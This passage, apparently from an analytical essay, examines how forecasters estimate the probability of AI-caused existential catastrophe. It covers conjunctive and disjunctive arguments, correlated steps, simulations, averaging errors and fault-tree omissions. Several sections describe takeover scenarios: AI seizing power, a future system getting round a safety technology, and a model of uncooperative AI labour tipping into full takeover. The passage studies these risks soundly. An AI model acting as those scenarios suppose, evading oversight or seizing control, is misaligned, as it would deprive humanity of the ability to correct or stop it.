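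The survival stories have the same mathematical form as Carlsmith's premises, because doom still requires a series of things to go wrong, but now the sceptic has to defend assumptions. A sceptic can usually find something far-fetched in a detailed account of how AI destroys humanity. But the sceptic must also offer an account when asked how humanity survives for thousands of years alongside an increasingly powerful technology, and that account may be just as speculative.

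### Several routes to ruin

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it, rather than conjunctive, which would require all of them. He puts the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) leads to ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%. In his view, avoiding ruin requires three things: the world must be in a state where somebody can deploy AGI without another project causing a disaster, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations involved must handle the system sensibly.

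This structure can produce a very high P(doom) even when none of the individual probabilities is extreme. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 46% chance of being met, humanity would have about a 10% chance of surviving. In his review of Carlsmith, Soares gives a similar example with numbers that he says are not his own. In it, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so P(doom) is 77.5%.

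Carlsmith replied that the answer depends entirely on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might survive even if AGI arrived within 20 years, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve the problem if it is easy. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, P(doom) falls from 77.5% to about 54%, even though the probabilities of the three conditions haven't changed. A disjunctive argument therefore needs evidence that each failure would be fatal, as well as evidence that failures are likely.

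Other disjunctive models list separate causes of catastrophe. AI might seize power, help terrorists make a weapon, start a war between states, allow a dictator to rule forever, or gradually take over so many decisions that people can't take them back. If these five routes were independent and each had a 5% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%. Carlsmith's premises cover only the route in which AI seizes power. Lifland put the probability of that route at 30%, and raised his figure to between 35% and 40% when he included every existential catastrophe involving AI.

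A single step in a chain can also be a disjunction, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI capable of human-level science and engineering could quickly outperform people, because any one of several advantages, such as greater speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If this is right, that step is more likely, but extinction would still require the other steps, because an AI that outperforms people might not try to harm them.

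### When the parts depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if forecasters estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps happened. If they estimate each step separately, they also need to know how the steps are related.

| Structure | If the parts are independent | If they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Six required steps, each 70% likely | 12% | 70% |
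| Four safeguards, each 50% likely to fail | 6% | 50% |
| Four safeguards, each 70% likely to fail | 24% | 70% |
| Five sufficient routes, each 5% likely | 23% | 5% |

When the parts tend to happen together, doom becomes more likely if it needs all of them and less likely if it needs only one. The right answer usually lies between the two columns, though it can fall outside them if some parts make others less likely.

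Steps are often correlated because they share a cause. Suppose we think the world is equally likely to be good or bad at managing dangerous technology. If it is good at this, each of four safeguards has a 20% chance of failing, and if it is bad, each has an 80% chance. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all four fail is 21%, rather than the 6% it would be if the failures were independent. One failure makes it more likely that the world is bad at this, so the chance that the next safeguard fails rises to 68%. That chance is 76% after two failures and 79% after three.

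In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggests some possible shared causes in the case of AI, including very fast progress and general incompetence. Another is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, may be right about the subject. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds to it. A forecaster could still treat these as correlated, because finding that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him about the others.

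A forecaster who lowers the probability of one route to extinction because of a safety policy may have to raise the probability of another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system in 2030 is able to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Nobody bans further development, because the better oversight has prevented the disaster that would have made a ban more likely. In 2040 a more powerful system gets round the same technology and destroys humanity. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar tension, in which restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may keep them away from terrorists but may also concentrate power in a few hands.

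### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages a candidate must survive, given Trump a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged his estimate had been far too low.

One unlikely result can't show that a forecast was unreasonable, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate might have been fair in advance. It objects to the probabilities Silver gave the later stages. They imply that if Trump had passed the first four stages, he would still have had only a 25% chance of passing the last two. But a candidate who has got that far has shown that many of the original reasons for doubting him were wrong.

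Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his main explanation, which is that forecasters should imagine a world where every earlier stage has happened and ask what they would believe then. Silver probably used the beliefs he held in 2015 instead. Forecasters can also go wrong because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so each extra stage lowers the total probability even when that stage is almost certain to happen. And some of the stages forecasters list may turn out to be unnecessary.

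Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% is mostly a product of this fallacy. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability near 50%. Multiplying premises at exactly 50% gives 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's answer falls between these.

However, Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, and his probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again gave about 5%. If the number of premises had determined his answer, using fewer should have raised it. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was used to the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares's answers rose from 69% with six premises to 77% with three, which he took as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy. The number of premises makes little difference for someone as pessimistic as Soares, but it largely determines the result for someone who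 gives each premise a probability of around 50%.

Yudkowsky's original essay, *the multiple stage fallacy*, advises against this style of reasoning altogether. It criticizes, among others, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, which preserves dead bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong at the earlier steps. If so, he was right to multiply them, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of each one's probability given that the earlier ones happened.

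Events with several demanding steps really are less likely than events with one. titotal points out that ignoring the length of a presidential campaign would have led people to overestimate the chances of earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who faded after a brief surge. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judges this as a single event may miss how much it requires. Carlsmith argues that forecasters have to judge which steps an argument actually contains, and that no rule about the number of steps can replace that judgement.

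The same bias that makes doom look unlikely when a critic adds more steps can make it look likely when a worrier adds more routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that people find moderate probabilities reasonable for separate routes too. Suppose a writer lists 20 independent ways for AI to cause doom, and a reader who doesn't want to seem overconfident gives each of them 5%. The chance of at least one happening is then 64%. If the right figure for each were 1%, it would be 18%.

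Carlsmith had also rewritten his premises as six ways in which things could turn out fine, any one of which would be enough. This gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that a list like this pushes the answer towards survival. Someone who gave each of the six a 50% chance would get a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He recommends listing everything that doom requires, separately listing everything that survival requires, and then reconciling the two.

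Carlsmith's premises give doom a 5% probability, and Soares's three conditions give survival a 22.5% probability. If both lists were complete, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to only 27.5%. A forecaster who found both sets of numbers plausible would have to decide what happens in the other 72.5% of cases, such as a world where AGI arrives early and causes serious damage but never takes control. Most of their P(doom) would depend on that decision.

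### What a breakdown is good for

Carlsmith said his main aim was to help people disagree productively, and his exchange with Soares did this. Much of their disagreement is about the step from AI causing a trillion dollars of damage to AI disempowering everyone. Soares thinks few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get a warning of that size. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get. He gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost around $10 trillion and which he predicted would not lead to a worldwide end to research that makes viruses more dangerous.

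Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage. He also said he was thinking of revising his 40% for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. Two people who had exchanged only their totals, 5% and 77%, would not have known to discuss how governments respond to disasters.

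Breaking the estimate into parts also helps people sort evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and treats the development of misaligned goals, the tendency to seek power and the disempowerment of humanity separately. An experiment in which an AI system learns the wrong goal supports the claim about misaligned goals, but provides little evidence about whether such a system could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

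Different parts of the model also call for different policies. Cappelen and colleagues argue that people who are counting on a ban should prepare to use accidents to build support for it, while those counting on oversight should invest in detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

The total is still useful as a check on a forecaster's overall judgement. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, yet he put the risk at 65%. The gap could mean that his later probabilities were too low, he was thinking of routes the six premises don't cover, or his overall judgement was too high. He can look into each possibility, which he would have had no reason to do if he had stated only the 65%.

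## What happens when the variables are uncertain or missing?

Forecasters who have settled on the steps that lead to extinction rarely know what probability to give each one. This is parameter uncertainty. Carlsmith dealt with it by recalculating his total with low and high values for every premise, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Forecasters can also choose the wrong steps or overlook some, which is model uncertainty, and changing the probabilities will never reveal it.

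### What a simulation adds

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each input with a distribution, which lists the values the input might have and how likely each one is. A computer draws a value for every input, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the product is low or high, which Carlsmith's range doesn't.

Suppose that extinction requires six steps and that each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If we run a simulation many times, picking one of the two values at random for each step and multiplying the six together, the median probability of extinction is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.07%, which comes from runs with three steps at each value. The mean is about 1.6%, more than 20 times as high. About one run in 64 has 90% for every step, which gives a 53% probability of extinction, and these rare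 runs account for more than half of the mean.

That mean can be calculated without a simulation. If the inputs vary independently, the mean of their product is the product of their means, which here is six 50% probabilities multiplied together, or 1.6%. Uncertainty about independent inputs therefore doesn't change the mean, however wide the distributions are, although it usually lowers the median. The mean does change if the inputs vary together. If all six steps are at 90% in a dangerous world and at 10% in an equally likely safe one, the mean rises from 1.6% to 27%.

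### From 18.7% to 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived, and said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would make it change direction. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay entered by a health economist, put the risk from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%.

The data came from a survey of 42 people in online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The economist adapted Carlsmith's premises, told respondents to assume that someone had invented AGI, and added a question to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

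| Question (each assumes a "yes" to those above) | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be strong incentives to build and use AGI? | 97.2% |
| Will aligned systems be much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that look attractive? | 72.8% |
| Will people avoid deliberately giving AGI a catastrophic task? | 62.5% |
| Will AGI get the power to do a lot of damage? | 85.1% |
| Will it permanently disempower nearly everyone? | 57.0% |
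| Would that be an existential catastrophe? | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

When the survey asked directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, so the respondents were fairly consistent.

The economist then generated 5,000 simulated forecasts. For each question, a forecast used the answer of a randomly chosen respondent, so it might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. About 51% of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Its 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the simulated forecasts.

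Low answers have a large effect on the total because high ones can't offset them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise that.

### The wrong kind of average

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it is never higher than the ordinary, arithmetic mean. A reader objected to the essay's use of it with an example about coins. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one of which lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The probability that the chosen coin lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%, because heads and tails are symmetric in this example. The geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 10%. This can't be the right probability, because the same calculation gives about 10% for tails, and the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

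The economist replied that the essay averages odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the two coins have odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%, which resolves the contradiction.

But averaging the odds still fails when the coins aren't mirror images. Suppose one lands heads 1% of the time and the other 49%. Over many repetitions, 25% of the tosses would be heads, but the geometric mean of the odds implies 9%. Someone who believed the 9% figure would refuse a gamble that pays $80 on heads and costs $20 on tails, although it earns an average of $5 a toss.

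The simulated forecasts are too high to give an overall risk of 1.6%. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions gives 9.7% without any simulation. The 18.7% in the table is higher because the economist averaged the odds for each question, which pushes answers that are mostly high even higher.

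Mixing different respondents' answers also lowered the result. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and people pessimistic about one question may well be pessimistic about others. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the arithmetic mean was about 17%, though unanswered questions may explain part of the difference. A few very low answers also reduced the geometric mean. Removing extreme answers raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

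The essay defends its scepticism about means with an example from Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see an empty sky. The example shows that the mean can be a poor guide to the number of civilisations, but the probability that aliens exist is still a mean, since it is 50%, the average of 100% for heads and 0% for tails.

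Means can be even less informative about waiting times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI research that speeds up further AI research, so that progress explodes if the returns to research exceed a critical value. The smaller the excess over that value, the longer the wait for the explosion. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the wait is ten years divided by the excess, and the excess is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The median wait is 20 years, but the mean is infinite because an excess very close to zero produces an enormously long wait. The median is therefore more informative for planning, although someone betting on whether an event will happen at all needs the mean of its possible probabilities.

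Whichever mean is used, the essay's other claim, that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, depends on treating each simulated forecast as a possible world with its own level of risk. The survey had no question about such worlds. One respondent might think that survival depends on a coin toss in 2040. Another might think that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Both would put the risk at 50%, but only the second thinks the world could be either low-risk or high-risk. The simulation treats both respondents the same way, so the 3% claim mostly describes disagreement among 42 people. This objection doesn't address whether a geometric mean is a good way to pool several people's forecasts.

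### When the argument itself is flawed

Every run of a simulation uses the same model, so thousands of runs can't expose a false assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for one. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind an estimate is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

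Splitting each term into two factors, by the same multiplication rule that gave Carlsmith his running total, gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". A report on a risk can supply only P(X | A), because it can't fully allow for its own mistakes.

Suppose a report estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The possibility that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was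 sound.

The true figure may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument had ignored the selection effect Ćirković described, that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet.

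An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had a good theory, but their model left out the decay of one of the particles involved, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough, and calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

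P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For an estimate of AI risk, the theory might be that systems with goals tend to seek power, the model might be Carlsmith's list of six premises, and the calculation is multiplying the premises' probabilities. Someone who is 80% confident in the theory, 65% in the model and 97% in the calculation should put the chance that all three are sound at about 50%. Arithmetic mistakes do occur in this field, as in Cappelen and colleagues' range for a hesitant pessimist, but doubts about the theory and the model will usually matter more.

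Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk of human extinction from AI. The table shows how the overall risk varies with our trust in the argument and with the risk if the argument is unsound.

| Risk if the argument is unsound | 90% likely to be sound | 50% likely to be sound | 10% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 12% | 20% | 28% |

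If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, the overall risk can be anywhere from 5.5% to 20%. Ord and colleagues thought that correcting for possible flaws in an argument would hardly matter for moderate probabilities and might change 10% to 10.001%, but they were considering arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. For AI, the correction is large enough to affect decisions. Its direction depends on the risk if the argument is unsound, which is the number people find hardest to estimate.

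It helps to ask how an argument that puts the risk at 10% might fail. If AI systems never develop goals of their own, the risk may be far below 10%. If the theory is right but the model has missed some routes to extinction, the risk is higher. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the risk is 1%, a 30% chance that the model is incomplete and the risk is 20%, and a 50% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 10%. Their overall estimate would be 11.2%, close to the original 10% even though they think the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed.

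Additional arguments reduce the problem if they don't share weaknesses. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would decay quickly, that any stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars we can still see. Each argument covers the case where the previous one fails. Estimates of AI risk are less protected in this way because several models can rely on the same assumption about how AI systems acquire goals.

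### Up, down or towards the middle?

Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning usually makes extreme estimates less extreme. Thorstad's figure of 0.00002% was the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed, and the risk is 5% in that case, the estimate rises to 0.05%, which is 2,500 times as high. Similarly, if an argument implies a 99% risk but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 30% in that case, the estimate falls to about 92%.

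A forecaster who doubts an argument should move their estimate towards what they would believe without it, which isn't necessarily closer to 50%. If an argument implies a 10% risk and the forecaster would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, doubting the argument is a reason to go below 10%.

Parameter uncertainty can also move an estimate towards 50%, depending on how people express that uncertainty. A forecaster who says "about 1%, give or take a factor of ten" might mean that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, in which case the mean is 3.7%. If the forecaster meant instead that every value from 0% to 2% was equally likely, the mean would still be 1%. Similarly, an estimate of 99% falls to about 97% if odds of 990 to 1, 99 to 1 and 9.9 to 1 are equally likely.

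Leaving out a variable can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a model puts the probability of extinction at 5%. If its author has overlooked another condition that extinction requires, and that condition has a 50% chance of being met, the estimate should be 2.5%. If the author has instead overlooked an independent route to extinction with a 5% risk of its own, the estimate should be almost 10%. A forecaster who suspects that something is missing has to consider whether it is more likely to be a condition or a route before adjusting the estimate.

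A critic might object that this reasoning would also make us worry about dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that destruction seems just as likely if we don't drop the pencil, so the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities don't obviously cancel out for AI, because people have proposed specific ways in which building it could cause extinction. Still, anyone comparing a pause with continued development should allow for mistakes in the arguments about both.

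### One number or a range?

The economist who entered the contest later defended distributions with an example about a house. A buyer learns that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says the risk is 50% in houses wired by an incompetent electrician called Smith and 1% in the others. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses.

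The buyer's probability of a fire this year is still 10%, so the fair price of insurance is unchanged. But the buyer now has a good reason to find out who did the wiring, and will also learn more from experience. If a year passes without a fire, the buyer's probability of a fire the next year falls to 6%. If there is a fire and someone repairs the house but not the wiring, it rises to 46%. If every house had the same 10% risk, the buyer's estimate would stay at 10% whether or not there was a fire.

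A range of probabilities for AI is useful when the forecaster explains what would lead to each end. For example, a forecaster might say "2% if current training methods still work on much more capable systems, and 30% if they don't." Other people then know to investigate whether those methods will still work. A bare "2% to 30%" doesn't give them that information, and it also leaves them to guess the middle. For Carlsmith's 1% to 40%, the arithmetic midpoint is 20.5% and the geometric midpoint is 6.3%.

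A range can describe disagreement between people or the uncertainty in a single estimate. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. That range shows disagreement between the researchers, each of whom may have been quite sure. The language models also gave lower and upper bounds for their own estimates. Newer models gave higher upper bounds than older ones, but their lower bounds and best estimates showed no clear change, so a single number from each model would have hidden the difference. A language model can give a wide range without having any more information about the risk.

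Anyone who gives a range still has to choose a number when making a decision. If a treaty is worth signing only if the risk is above 5%, an official who puts the risk between 1% and 40% still has to sign or not sign, and either decision implies a view about which part of the range to take seriously. The most honest answer therefore gives a single probability for decisions, along with a range and the reasons for it, because leaving out the single number hides the choice.

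### What recent models leave out

Most quantitative models of AI risk from 2025 and 2026 estimate narrower harms rather than P(doom), especially harms from AI-assisted cyberattacks, for which some data exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is based on a review of this work and discussions with 22 experts. It describes the six-step method of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses historical data to estimate the harm from attacks without AI, asks experts how much AI changes each step of an attack, and combines their answers in a simulation. There is no comparable historical data to start from for loss of control over AI.

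A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), draws its samples from a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend directly on which others. The network can represent some of the correlations that ruined the survey simulation. Jackson and colleagues found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas, mathematical functions that describe how variables move together, but notes that the right one can be hard to choose. Adding correlations to a model also means adding quantities that someone has to estimate, and the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 pairs with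 five inputs to 45 with ten.

Models can also omit whole scenarios. Since nobody can model every kind of attack, experts at the workshop suggested treating many results as lower bounds. This makes sense when the total is the sum of harm from separate scenarios, but the estimate for each scenario can still be too high. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random and each causes a random amount of damage. Insurers can use past claims to estimate how often events happen and how much damage they cause. According to the paper, people may fail to anticipate some of the ways AI could cause extreme harm, and the model can't include events nobody has thought of.

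Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe from those that happen without it. People could lose control through gradual institutional change, so a model that begins with a sudden disaster would give that route a probability of zero. They don't estimate the probability of either kind of outcome, because that would require an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence.

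*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, comes closer to modelling a takeover. It divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative systems. Its inputs include how fast each kind reproduces, how often developers accidentally create uncooperative systems, and how quickly people detect and correct them. A simulation varies the uncertain rates and shows the range containing 85% of the results. The group treats more than 10% uncooperative labour as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, according to EleutherAI's *A visual explainer*, and small changes can tip the model into a complete takeover. If the real world is that close to a tipping point, leaving out even a minor variable could reverse the outcome, and the 85% range would not show this.

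Some researchers use judgement to adjust for missing variables. In *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, people discussing an earlier model wanted it to give more weight to outside evidence, such as financial markets not behaving as if AI would soon transform the economy. This may correct an obvious omission, but the weight given to the markets is another uncertain input.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the most cautious approach. It assesses the evidence for several properties that could contribute to a loss of control but does not combine them into one estimate. Loss of control may require all of these properties and something more, and no validated model specifies how they combine. The review calls loss of control "weakly plausible", which summarizes the evidence and doesn't imply a percentage.

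Models of AI catastrophe are hard to validate because there are no past catastrophes to compare them with, whereas an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to models that have performed well, and nobody yet has the results needed to do this for AI catastrophes. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't all omit the same thing. Models can still sometimes guide a decision when their estimates differ widely. For example, if they all rank a set of safety measures in the same order, a government with a limited budget knows which one to fund first.

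## Can all plausible futures be listed or sampled?

One way to avoid leaving important futures out of a model is to include all of them. Suppose a forecaster writes down 20 yes-or-no questions about AI, such as whether governments will agree to a pause and whether AI systems will learn to copy themselves without permission. The outcome space, meaning the set of all futures that need a probability, then contains every combination of answers. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which a laptop can go through in seconds.

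For simplicity, suppose AI causes extinction if at least 14 of the 20 questions turn out badly, and people survive otherwise. Then 60,460 combinations lead to extinction. The table shows the risk of extinction if the questions are independent and all have the same chance of turning out badly.

| Chance that each question turns out badly | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.65% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
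| 60% | 25% |

Every row includes the same complete set of fatal combinations, but the risk in the last row is nearly 40 times the risk in the first. Even giving every combination the same probability, as in the middle row, requires an argument.

The answers to real questions about AI also depend on one another. For 20 yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who lets each answer depend on two earlier ones needs up to 75 probabilities. If every answer can depend on all the others, the forecaster needs 1,048,575, one for each combination of answers except the last, whose probability follows because they must all sum to 1. The forecaster has to supply these probabilities, even though they are what the forecast was meant to find.

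### What more runs can fix

With five possible answers to each question, there would be about 95 trillion combinations, too many to go through one by one. A computer can sample them instead, as a Monte Carlo simulation does. If the model implies a probability p, the result of n runs will typically miss it by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a probability of 10%, this sampling error is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 0.03 with a million. It doesn't depend on the number of combinations. For the same reason, a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as informative in a country of 300 million people as in a country of three million.

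Unlike a poll, which samples actual voters, a simulation samples futures that its author's assumptions produce. If those assumptions imply a 10% risk of extinction and better ones would imply 30%, a million runs will give an answer very close to 10%. The large number of runs removes almost all of the sampling error but leaves the 20-point error caused by the assumptions. Readers may also mistake the tiny margin of error for the uncertainty about extinction.

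More runs also can't produce a future that the questions don't describe. A forecaster could use judgement to allow for such futures, but people seem to be bad at allowing for missing possibilities, even with familiar machines.

### The car that wouldn't start

Engineers use fault trees to organise the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, with the main kinds of cause on branches below it and more specific causes below those. Fault trees are especially useful for new technologies with no record of accidents. One from 1974 sets out how radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit might escape, with branches for volcanic activity, a meteorite and accidental drilling.

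Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results. One group of students saw six kinds of cause and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the six. All the students were told that the named causes were probably incomplete. They then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

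| Cause | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

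In the first short tree, "all other problems" also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Based on the answers of students who saw the full tree, its probability should have risen to 46.8%. It rose to only 14.0%, and students assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. The experiment tested whether people were consistent and did not check their answers against garage records.

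The students may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, had less need to rely on the drawing. Their figure for "all other problems" rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, when it should have risen to 44.1%. They therefore moved about 40% of the omitted causes' probability to that category, compared with about 16% for students who saw the same short tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the 40% is imprecise, but the mechanics clearly still underestimated the causes that the tree left out.

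In a second study, people who saw a short tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. This result matters more for P(doom), because someone who works from a short list of routes to extinction may overestimate each route's share of the risk and still underestimate the total.

A list can also include every part of a system but miss the ways those parts fail together. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. They also note that dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can be larger than before. A list of AI safeguards could likewise omit what people do once they feel safe.

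### How detail changes a judgement

Describing one side of a question in more detail can change the answer. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For instance, people tend to judge death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than death from "an accident".

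In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a description into parts tends to increase its support. Suppose the support for "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" is 1 and the support for "it won't" is 4, which puts the estimated risk at 20%. If describing several routes to catastrophe doubles its support, the estimate rises to 33%. If describing several ways to survive doubles the support for survival instead, the estimate falls to 11%. Doubling both leaves it at 20%.

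Experiments confirmed that detail shifts judgements in both of these ways. The theory also implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the total could be higher or lower. The formula is therefore only an approximation. Tversky and Koehler found that detail had a weaker effect when people judged frequencies, but judging frequencies doesn't help with an event that has never happened.

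A questioner can have a similar influence by choosing the partition, meaning the division of the outcome space into separate cases that together cover all of it. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that people's answers lean towards an equal split among the cases on the list, perhaps because people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little. Suppose someone's evidence supports a 10% risk of catastrophe, but they move only halfway there from an equal split:

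| Cases on the list | Starting point | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophe, four kinds of survival | 20% | 15% |
| Catastrophe, survival | 50% | 30% |
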